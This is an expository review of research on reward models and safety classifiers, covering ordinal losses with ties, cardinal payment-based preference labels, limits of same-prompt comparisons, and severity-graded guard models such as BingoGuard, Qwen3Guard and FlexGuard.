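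A second experiment suggests that developers shouldn't discard ties. Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the decided pairs with ties, keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 76.6% with no ties to 77.5% with three quarters ties for Llama, and from 83.2% to 82.4% for Gemma. The ties also made the models far less overconfident. Gemma's average loss, measured against the true shares, was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. A model that gave both answers in every pair even odds would score 0.69. Training collapsed when all the pairs were ties, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

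### Learned cut-points in practice

Lambert's survey of current practice, from September 2026, still finds no standard way to use preference strength. The broadest test so far is by Afsharrad and colleagues, from March 2026. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtler differences, for a total of twelve settings. They compared three fixed-number losses with three ordinal ones. Of the ordinal losses, the symmetric version forces the cut-points for "A is better" to mirror those for "B is better", while the asymmetric version learns them separately. The all-threshold version adds a penalty for every cut-point on the wrong side of the gap, so the total penalty grows with the number of levels by which a prediction is off.

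| Loss | Mean on RewardBench | Mean on RM-Bench | Settings led, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss has the highest average score on both benchmarks, about two points above the margin and scaled losses. But with Mistral trained on HelpSteer2, the scaled loss did better on RewardBench, scoring 80.0% compared with 77.9% for the symmetric ordinal loss. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

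The other two ordinal losses did no better overall than the margin and scaled losses, so a proper statistical model of the raters isn't enough to explain the result. Symmetry seems to matter because the order in which a form lists the answers is arbitrary, so separate cut-points can capture only noise and a habit of favoring one position.

The twelve settings do not include plain Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with the symmetric ordinal loss only for Llama trained on HelpSteer2, where the ordinal loss reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. This is a large improvement, but it may not hold for other models.

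Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the errors became much milder. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.83 on average, while the ordinal model's average was 0.50, or 87% lower. But these are raw score gaps, and the two models don't share a scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make its errors ten times as large without changing its rankings. The researchers also deliberately restrain the ordinal model's scale by adding a penalty on large cut-points, which keeps the scores small too. Without the penalty, training could lower the loss just by inflating the scores and cut-points. In the earlier example, a "slightly better" pair with a score gap of 1, between cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5, had a loss of 1.41. Doubling the gap and the cut-points lowers the loss to 0.77 without improving the model's judgment.

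The plain model had no comparable limit, so it could keep widening its gaps with every pass through the data. The researchers trained for up to eight passes, although Wang and colleagues had found that more than one made Bradley-Terry models overfit. A fair comparison divides each model's errors by that model's typical gap. If the plain model's scores were spread 7.6 times as widely as the ordinal model's, its errors would be no worse by this measure. The raw figures do show that the plain model was badly overconfident, because a gap of 3.83, read as a probability, means 98% confidence in the wrong answer.

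A model with cut-points can also predict which strength a rater will choose. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric ordinal model predicted the exact level, out of seven, for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences, so a model that always answered "about equal" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model has learned something about strength, but not much. On its training data it was exactly right 60.2% of the time, so much of what it learned didn't carry over to new pairs.

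Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cut-points to models already trained with the other losses. The best of these models predicted the exact level for 16.1% of pairs and came within one level for 48.7%, which is worse than always answering "about equal". They take this as proof that the cut-points must be learned during training. But they fitted them on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where the gaps between scores may be unusually wide. Fitting them on fresh pairs would be a fairer test.

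In a last set of experiments, they damaged the HelpSteer2 labels before training the symmetric model.

| Damage to the labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Every label moved one level up or down | 84.6% | 64.7% |
| A quarter replaced at random | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| Half replaced at random | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| All replaced at random | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Moving every label by one level did almost no harm. This shows that a reward model can rank answers about as well when the recorded strengths are off by a level, provided that the winners are right. The shift never reverses a winner, because a "slightly better" becomes at worst a tie. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise "systematic", but each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors average out. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when raters are biased in one direction, for example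 toward the answer listed second.

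## Weighing one serious fault against several small ones

Most tests of reward models count every pair once, whether the worse answer contains a typo or recommends a lethal dose. Training on plain comparisons does the same. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, trace the problem to the data rather than the loss function. They argue that a developer can't learn how to trade one prompt off against another from comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

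One example compares two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on the other two. Counting wins puts B ahead, two to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 units and each style improvement 0.2, A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

The developer faces this choice only if no available model does both. To show that training involves such trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be noise, since one pair can get worse without helping any other.

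### Two overseers with identical records

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find an overseer's most preferred model from choices between answers to the same prompt alone, if it has to work for every possible overseer and every set of available models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt and model B to the second. Suppose one overseer, Carla, cares more about the first prompt and prefers A overall, while another, Dan, cares more about the second and prefers B. They choose the same answer on each prompt, so their datasets are identical. The training method therefore returns the same model for both, and it is the wrong model for one of them.

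Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Carla and Dan would agree on those too. Strength labels help only if they mean the same thing on every prompt. If they both judge "significantly better" relative to what is usual for that kind of question, their answers may still be identical.

The theorem doesn't establish how much a developer loses. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) addresses this by treating each user question as a voter and each strategy the model has learned as a candidate. In one of the paper's examples, the model can't distinguish between three questions, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The table adds concrete numbers to this example.

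| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total but doesn't give the best answer to any question. Standard RLHF in effect awards 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so the direct strategy wins with 4 points, against 3 for the cautious one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is why comparisons tend to suppress habits such as double-checking, which make an answer slightly worse on easy problems and much better on hard ones.

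They also prove that the loss can be large even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any pretrained model and any training method, in some cases the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is again a worst-case result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses the related problem of raters who care to different degrees, and notes that a model trained on comparisons may still come close to the best one.

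Whitfill and Slocum rule out all methods based on ordinal comparisons in their abstract, but their theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If Carla says which of the two models she prefers overall, that is also an ordinal judgment, and it is enough to choose between them. This is difficult in practice because a labeler might need weeks to form a view of two real models.

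*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier question that also spans prompts. The annotator sees two comparisons and says which preference is stronger. This could establish that the medical correction outweighs each style improvement separately. Testing whether it outweighs both together would take further comparisons, with improvements of intermediate size.

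The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer such questions about a sample of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A language model trained on its answers beat plain DPO 62% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with margins from ratings, although the judge was another reward model. On RewardBench the methods scored about the same. In their larger experiments, the researchers treated the preference with the bigger gap in UltraFeedback ratings as the stronger one, but those gaps measure differences in answer quality and don't account for how much the prompt matters.

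### Why winning nearly every time doesn't measure importance

Bradley-Terry distances reflect only how consistently people choose, so they can't supply the missing weights. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people will choose the corrected version nearly every time, whether the correction fixes a spelling mistake or a medical error. If people choose each correction 99% of the time, model B's two small improvements together count for twice as much as model A's medical correction.

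*ResponseRank* (2025) argues that reward models often learn the strength of preferences from ordinary training anyway, partly because of how they generalize. But generalizing from similar pairs can only recover how often people choose an answer, and people reject an answer with an obvious typo about as often as one that recommends an obvious poison.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't show how good those answers are overall, since adding 5 points to every answer would change none of the comparisons. This is harmless when choosing between models, because every model has to answer every prompt, but it matters when developers filter a dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer ratings with and without each prompt's average rating. In the larger of two model sizes, the version without the averages was slightly better at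 ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). However, when each version kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers kept by the version without the averages were rated 0.12 points lower on the 0–4 scale. The averages set a starting point for each prompt, but they don't show how much a one-point improvement on that prompt is worth.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

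Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask for an amount of money. The labeler picks the better answer and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If $w$ is that payment, the loss is

$$L = (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2,$$

so training moves the gap between the two scores toward the payment. A version for language models, cardinal DPO, does the same without a separate reward model. The researchers prove that, with accurate payments for every possible pair, maximizing the average of the learned rewards always selects the most preferred model.

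With limited data or a limited model, squared error overweights large payments. Predicting half of a $10 gap gives a loss of 25, while predicting half of a 20-cent gap gives a loss of 0.01, so a payment 50 times as large produces a loss 2,500 times as large.

Five labelers stated payments for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, drawn from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They reported that each judgment took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

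The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and plain DPO did so in 83.3%. The difference comes from the 48 cases where the methods disagreed. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and plain DPO in 16, counting ties as right for both. Counting wins was therefore adequate most of the time, and using payments corrected a good share of the remaining errors. The result may somewhat overstate cardinal DPO's advantage, because the researchers piloted several labeling setups and expanded one that looked promising.

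In a second experiment, a reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores. Cardinal DPO achieved about 50% more reward than plain DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than plain DPO did after 14,000. This shows that training can use accurate gap sizes, but it doesn't show that people can provide them.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real payments.

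| Measure | Plain DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on important pairs and worse on stylistic ones, as the theory predicts. But a coin toss would rank 50% of pairs correctly, so neither model learned much about which answers people prefer. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the setting that holds the model close to its starting point. At a lower $\beta$, cardinal DPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and plain DPO 50%, while at a higher $\beta$ both ranked only 34% correctly. Still, cardinal DPO had higher payment-weighted accuracy at all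 three settings.

Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for this experiment. The two style figures match 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so the difference between them could come from very few pairs. On Arena Hard, which has 500 prompts, the gap is roughly ten wins.

### What a 56% lower error measures

Whitfill and Slocum also checked how well each model predicted the payments on held-out pairs. Cardinal DPO's average squared error was 56% lower than plain DPO's. They take this as evidence that the payments contain information that Bradley-Terry training misses.

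This result is evidence that the payments aren't pure noise, since training on noise wouldn't help predict new payments. But only one of the models had trained on payments, so it would have an advantage whatever the labelers were responding to. If they had paid a dollar for every extra hundred words, cardinal DPO would have learned that too. Length does sway people. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 530 participants that each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an opening answer by 1.57.

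The researchers' two sample pairs show a similar limit. The pair with a high payment (6.34) compares a full answer about data structures with a spreadsheet error message. In the pair with a low payment (0.13), both answers explain the term "nuclear family", one more formally than the other. The labelers could evidently tell a missing answer from a plain one, but that is much easier than deciding how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one dangerous dose.

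Whitfill and Slocum's other argument against Bradley-Terry is that the payments don't follow a logistic distribution. This is a weak objection, because the model's logistic curve describes the random error in judging a single pair. It doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another.

### Can people put a price on an answer?

Nobody in the study paid anything. Economists prefer a procedure in which participants name a maximum price, the experimenter draws a price at random, and participants buy at that price if it is no higher than their bid. This makes an honest bid the best strategy. Whitfill and Slocum judge the procedure impractical for AI answers and cite earlier findings that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. Exaggeration would matter if labelers exaggerated more for faults that sound shocking, but not if they exaggerated everything by the same factor, because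 doubling every value doesn't change which model is best.

Other studies of hypothetical payments for AI give mixed results. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to bid for weekly subscriptions to four models. The average bids ranked the models in the same order as the ratings, and a participant's bids and ratings agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, collected bids of up to $15 from 117 people and found no significant link between the bids and their ratings of a model's style. The bids averaged $6.70 with a standard deviation of $4.21, so differences between people may have hidden a modest effect. *LifeVal* (2026) used stated payments to rank everyday tasks by importance and found only a moderate correlation (an $R^2$ of about 0.4) with outside measures such as household spending and wages. None of these studies had a true measure of importance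 to check the payments against.

Different people also use dollars differently. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge companies in product liability cases. On a bounded scale, participants largely agreed on how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) describes this as typical of scales with no upper limit, and Sunstein later attributed it to the lack of a shared reference point. Exxon funded the study, and fining a company differs from paying for a better answer, but both require turning a feeling into dollars, which is similarly difficult.

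Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. This treats someone who pays $10 for medical corrections and $1 for style the same as someone who pays $100 and $10. It doesn't remove their disagreement with a labeler who pays $10 and $8, who values style more relative to medical corrections. Only one labeler judged each training pair, so such disagreements can't be distinguished from mistakes in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers' judgments matched about 67% of the time. The researchers also tried setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking labelers to value others relative to it. This supplies the reference point that dollar amounts lack, but they pooled both kinds of answer and don't report which worked better.

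The method also assumes that value is linear in money, so that one improvement worth $100 counts as much as 500 worth 20 cents each. This is reasonable for small sums. But the labelers earned about $15 an hour, and no sum they could plausibly offer reflects how bad a fatal overdose is for the person who takes it. A user's willingness to pay also leaves out harm to others, since a would-be poisoner would pay extra for the dangerous answer.

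Choosing between the models requires knowing how often each prompt occurs, even if the value assigned to each answer is correct. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains the medical question, and model B's better style is worth 20 cents in each of the other 999. B's style is then worth about $200 in total, compared with A's $100 advantage on the medical question. The mix of prompts in the training data therefore acts as a second set of weights, and it may not match the mix that users send.

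### Severity levels with agreed weights

A developer could instead have raters grade each fault as minor, serious or severe, and fix the weights in advance at, say, 1, 10 and 100. If the levels are defined the same way on every prompt, this largely answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection. Carla and Dan would have to grade the faults differently or argue openly about the weights, and the training method could respond to either.

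Sunstein and colleagues proposed much the same for juries. Jurors would rate a case on a bounded scale or rank it among example cases, and a formula based on data from the whole population would convert the result into dollars. The examples matter because people who see a case alone tend to rate it near the middle of a bounded scale. They found that people agreed more on rankings than on absolute ratings, but this agreement may not extend to AI outputs on which people's values differ.

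The weights remain arbitrary. A model with one severe fault scores better than a model with 11 minor faults if a severe fault counts as 10 minor ones, but much worse if it counts as 100. Severity levels also treat all severe faults as equal, whether they endanger one reader or thousands, and a slightly stricter rater can multiply the weight of a borderline fault by ten. Measuring differences in quality among harmless answers still requires a separate signal.

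Developers can at least repeat the comparison with a range of weights to check whether the arbitrary choice of weight affects the decision. In the three-prompt example, model A wins whenever the medical correction is worth more than two style improvements, so people who disagree about whether it is worth 10 or 500 would still choose the same model.

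## Safety classifiers with two labels, several levels or a risk score

A safety filter has to block or pass each message, usually within a fraction of a second. Developers give this job to a guard model, a language model used as a safety classifier. It reads the user's prompt, the assistant's response or both.

Most guard models answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe". A language model's probabilities for its next word come from raw scores called logits. If the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" are $z_u$ and $z_s$, the probability of "unsafe" is

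$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}.$$

With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, for example, $p$ is 0.82. The filter flags the text if $p$ is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches more violations but causes more false alarms. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source filter that works this way and lets each customer choose a threshold without retraining the model.

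### Why the probability of "unsafe" isn't a severity score

Training doesn't reward a guard for giving more harmful answers a higher probability of being unsafe, so an answer scored 0.95 may be no worse than one scored 0.7. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the guard gives to the correct label. Suppose one answer insults the user for asking about painkillers and another recommends 12 grams a day. If every labeler calls both unsafe, the loss is lowest when the guard gives both a probability of 1. If only one labeler in five objects to "a couple of tablets whenever it hurts", the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.2, even though that answer could kill someone.

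In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a safety classifier's probability of "unsafe" rises with severity, using harmful responses that people had graded from level 1 to level 4. For two existing classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability didn't rise steadily with severity. Llama Guard 3's average was above 0.9 at every level. The researchers also took 279 prompts with several responses each and ranked each prompt's responses by probability. This ranking contradicted the severity ranking for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3 and 70 with MD-Judge.

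Llama Guard 3 flagged just 10% of the level-1 responses but 77% of those at level 3, so severity strongly affects whether it flags a response. At these rates, the averages above 0.9 can only cover the responses it flagged. Among those, the probability is a poor guide to which are worse, but these results don't show that it is useless as a guide to severity across all responses.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes separate probability and severity scores, and defines the probability score as the likelihood that a response belongs to a harm category. By default, Google's filter uses the probability score to decide what to block, according to the company's *SafetySetting* reference page. Customers can instead choose a method called "severity", which Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* documentation describes as using both scores.

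### A label for disputed cases

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a third label, "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or may differ between applications.

The team had few examples labeled controversial, so they used disagreement between models to label more. They split their training data in half and trained two models on one half, with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples. This made one model more permissive than the other. Both models then labeled the other half, and the team labeled a text controversial when the two models disagreed. They repeated the procedure with the halves swapped and used a larger model to correct labeling errors.

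The middle label therefore marks text whose classification changes with the training mix, which means that the text is close to the models' decision boundary, not that it is moderately harmful. The vague advice about tablets might be labelled controversial, while both models might classify a crude insult as unsafe with high confidence.

A customer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 scores in each mode. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of flags that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of violations caught. If 60% of a guard's flags are correct and it catches 80% of violations, its F1 is 69%.

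| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest (responses) | 92.1 | 93.7 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode gains 14 points on ToxicChat and loses 15 on Aegis, with no change to the model. The people who labeled these test sets used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A smaller Qwen3Guard trained without the middle label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, in both cases between the strict and loose scores of its counterpart trained with that label. A guard's score on a two-label benchmark thus depends partly on how well its policy matches the benchmark's. The problem is mostly confined to prompts, since the two modes differ by less than two points on six of the seven English response sets.

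The 8-billion-parameter model's reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each test set. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. To benefit from the better mode, a customer needs some labeled examples to find out which one fits their own policy.

Wang and Li object that a "controversial" label raises the cost of human review, since someone has to decide what to do with the disputed cases. They also point out that a customer must accept or reject all controversial text together, whether it concerns politics or drugs. Their preferred remedy, an adjustable probability threshold, avoids the extra review. But it still sorts text by the model's confidence, so equally doubtful cases get the same treatment whether their consequences are severe or trivial.

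Developers can instead define a middle label by what the text contains. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades the reasoning that models write before they answer. Its "potentially harmful" level covers text that hints at a harmful method but leaves out the details someone would need to carry it out. Reviewers can check whether a text fits this definition by reading it, without knowing what label any classifier gave it.

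### Levels that grade the harm

Yin and colleagues extended the same idea to four levels of harm, plus level 0 for safe text. Their rules cover 11 topics and use seven features of a response, such as whether it discusses, explains or endorses the harmful act, whether it affects individuals or whole groups, and whether it warns or encourages. For invasion of privacy, discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3 and directly actionable instructions are level 4. On a sample of 200 responses, annotators reached an ordinal Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67.

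The levels expose a weakness that a single detection rate would hide.

| Guard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

The table shows the share of harmful responses that each guard flagged as unsafe. Some misses reflect policy rather than poor detection. Including level-1 responses in BingoGuard's own safe/unsafe training lowered its scores on other test sets, probably because such text counts as safe in those sets, so Yin and colleagues left these responses out. The table doesn't count false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would get 100% in every column.

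BingoGuard also predicts the level. Its F1, averaged over the levels, was 78%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o with five worked examples in the prompt. That comparison probably overstates BingoGuard's advantage. Models with safety training rarely write harmful text on request, so the researchers fine-tuned a separate generator for each level and used the generator's level as the training label. The generators had learned from human-checked examples produced in the same way as the test responses, so a classifier could do well partly by recognizing each level's writing style.

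The BingoGuard paper's abstract attributes significantly better detection to severity levels, but the paper's experiment doesn't support this. BingoGuard's average F1 on public test sets was 84.1 with the severity task and 84.5 without it. On the paper's own test set, detection was 79.2% with the task and 78.9% without it. Severity examples made up less than 5% of the training data, so a larger share might have had more effect.

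PKU-SafeRLHF grades harm by its consequences, including how many people it affects and who would have to respond. Its classifier was 85% accurate on severity overall, but performance varied widely between levels. Ji and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. The classifier labeled only 64% of the severe cases as severe. It probably gave most of the others a lower grade of harm rather than calling them safe, since it caught 94% of unsafe cases overall. But if a company used these labels to send only severe cases to its emergency team, the team would miss more than a third of the severe cases.

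Some commercial filters also grade content. Microsoft grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, its older Content Moderator used binary classification for each type of content.

### A risk score built from three guards' verdicts

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) uses disagreement among three existing guards to build a five-level safety scale for conversations about images. Each guard judged every request and response. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts and the other two guards have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers grouped these into five levels, from "safe core", where all three guards judge the text safe, to "unsafe core", where all three judge it unsafe. They used two datasets with known labels to check that the share of unsafe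 cases rose from each level to the next.

A small added network, the ordinal head, turns these levels into a score. It applies the latent-score model with four learned cut-points, which gives a probability $p_k$ for each level. The score is the average level, weighted by these probabilities and rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k - 1}{4}.$$

If the probabilities of levels 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the average level is 3.7 and the score is 67.5. During training, the target for each item also puts some weight on the neighboring levels, which discourages overconfidence.

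The score measures agreement among guards, so an insult and a lethal dose both belong at the top level if all three guards flag them. Large differences in score still match human perceptions of risk fairly well. Five annotators compared 600 pairs of items and could call a tie. They ordered the pair the same way as the scores 96.6% of the time when the gap was at least 50 points, and 86.8% of the time when it was 15 to 30 points. Gaps under 5 points, such as 62 versus 65, mean very little, because the annotators matched the scores' order only 34.4% of the time and saw many of the pairs as equal.

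The trained model exactly matched the level people assigned in 59.8% of another 600 cases, compared with 52.5% for its training labels, which were derived from the guards' votes. The model probably did better than its labels because errors in individual labels partly average out when it learns from 1.5 million of them.

Wang and colleagues also found that replacing two labels with five gave the largest single improvement in detecting unsafe content, at all three model sizes they tried. This differs from the BingoGuard result, but the two experiments used severity differently. Severity was a small extra task in BingoGuard, while in SafeAtlas-VL the five levels replaced the binary labels for the whole dataset and marked which cases were borderline.

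### One guard under three policies

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark that tests whether a guard still works when a company changes its policy, which none of the tests above measure. Its 4,000 items are half prompts and half responses, each assigned to one of five tiers (benign, low, moderate, high or extreme). The tiers depend on how clear the harmful intent is, how complete the harmful instructions are and how far the harm would reach.

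Three policies then set the cutoff at different tiers. The strict policy allows only benign text, the moderate one also allows low-risk text, and the loose one allows everything up to moderate risk. A low-risk item therefore violates the strict policy but not the other two, although its tier is the same under all three.

The researchers adjusted existing guards to make the comparison fair. For guards that output "safe" or "unsafe", they calculated the probability of "unsafe" and used 400 separate items to find the best threshold for each policy. For guards with severity levels, they chose the best cut-off level. They gave written rules for each policy to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.

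| Guard | Prompts: strict / moderate / loose | Responses: strict / moderate / loose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, tuned threshold | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
| BingoGuard, tuned level | 81.8 / 72.5 / 68.3 | 74.8 / 78.4 / 76.6 |
| GPT-5, written rules | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8, written rules | 78.1 / 79.9 / 73.8 | 73.5 / 81.2 / 73.7 |
| FlexGuard, tuned threshold | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |
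| Flagging everything | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for Qwen3Guard under each policy, although Wang and Li argue that its written output makes such thresholds impossible. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. Its probability doesn't separate moderate harm from high harm, and moving the threshold couldn't correct for that.

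Part of that 16-point fall occurs because violations are rarer under the loose policy, which lowers F1 even if a guard's error rates stay the same. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so violations make up 50% of the items under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. A guard that caught 85% of violations and wrongly flagged 15% of acceptable text would score 85 under the strict policy and 74 under the loose one. The last row of the table, calculated from the same proportions, shows the most extreme case of this effect.

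Qwen3Guard's results on responses are therefore better evidence of a real mismatch. Its lowest F1 on responses was 69.2, under the strict policy, where a high F1 should be easiest to get. That is barely above the 66.7 a guard would get by flagging every response. WildGuard did worse, with tuned scores on responses of 66.7 under the strict policy and 54.5 under the moderate one, exactly what a guard would get under each policy by flagging every response.

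### Training a score to follow severity

FlexGuard, the researchers' own safety classifier, gives each text a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. A company applies its policy by choosing a threshold for the score. The main difficulty was finding training data, because most public safety datasets have only two labels.

Ding and colleagues therefore had a strong LLM judge, Doubao-1.6-Pro, read each training example with the scoring rules and write a justification, a category and a score. They then adjusted the scores to fit the safe/unsafe labels in the source datasets, rescaling those of safe examples to between 0 and 40 and those of unsafe examples to between 40 and 100. An example labeled safe with a score of 80 drops to 32. The adjustment also changes scores that didn't conflict with the label. An unsafe example with a score of 50 rises to 70, which moves it from the moderate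 tier to the high one because each tier covers 20 points.

An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate the judge's justifications, categories and scores. Reinforcement learning then improved its accuracy. For a target score $r$ and a predicted score $\hat r$, the reward is

$$R = \pm 1 + 2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{\max(r,\,100-r)},$$

with +1 for the right category and −1 for the wrong one. If the target is 70 and the model predicts 50 with the right category, it earns 1 + 2 − 80/70, or 1.86. A perfect answer earns 3. Because the reward falls gradually with the error, the model can learn from a prediction that is close but not exact.

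With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard's worst result on prompts was 78.3, against 73.8 for the best of the other guards, Doubao-1.8. On responses, FlexGuard's continuous score did only one point better in the worst case than BingoGuard's four discrete levels of harm (75.8 against 74.8). A company without labeled examples can use the thresholds that the rules imply, 20, 40 and 60, which gave FlexGuard worst results of 76.6 on prompts and 75.8 on responses.

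The most useful experiment in the paper separates the effect of having a continuous score from the effect of learning about severity. The table shows the results for responses, both as an average over the three policies and for the worst policy.

| Training | Average F1 | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Safe/unsafe labels spread into random scores | 58.5 | 46.7 |
| Severity scores from the LLM judge | 75.3 | 72.8 |
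| The same, adjusted to fit the original safe/unsafe labels | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| With reinforcement learning that rewards only the category | 65.8 | 56.4 |
| Full method | 80.3 | 75.8 |

For the random scores, the researchers replaced each "safe" label with a random number from a distribution centered on 20 and each "unsafe" label with one from a distribution centered on 80. The model then produced continuous scores but did worse than with the plain labels. On prompts, the average hardly changed (64.6 against 64.3), while the worst result fell from 59.5 to 51.9. An insult and a lethal dose both get a random number near 80, so the extra digits contain no information about which is worse. Severity scores based on written rules raised the average on responses by more than ten points, because the judge had reread each text and recorded new information about it.

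The reinforcement learning results support the same conclusion. Rewarding only the category lowered the average from 77.7 to 65.8. The model apparently lost much of its ability to score severity when the reward did not depend on the score.

The severity scores depend on the judge's accuracy. Its labels matched human labels for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people less often. The judge was more reliable at ranking severity than at choosing the exact tier, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between its scores and the human tiers. Exact tiers are harder to agree on than safe/unsafe labels, but disagreement on about a third of items is still high for labels used to train a filter.

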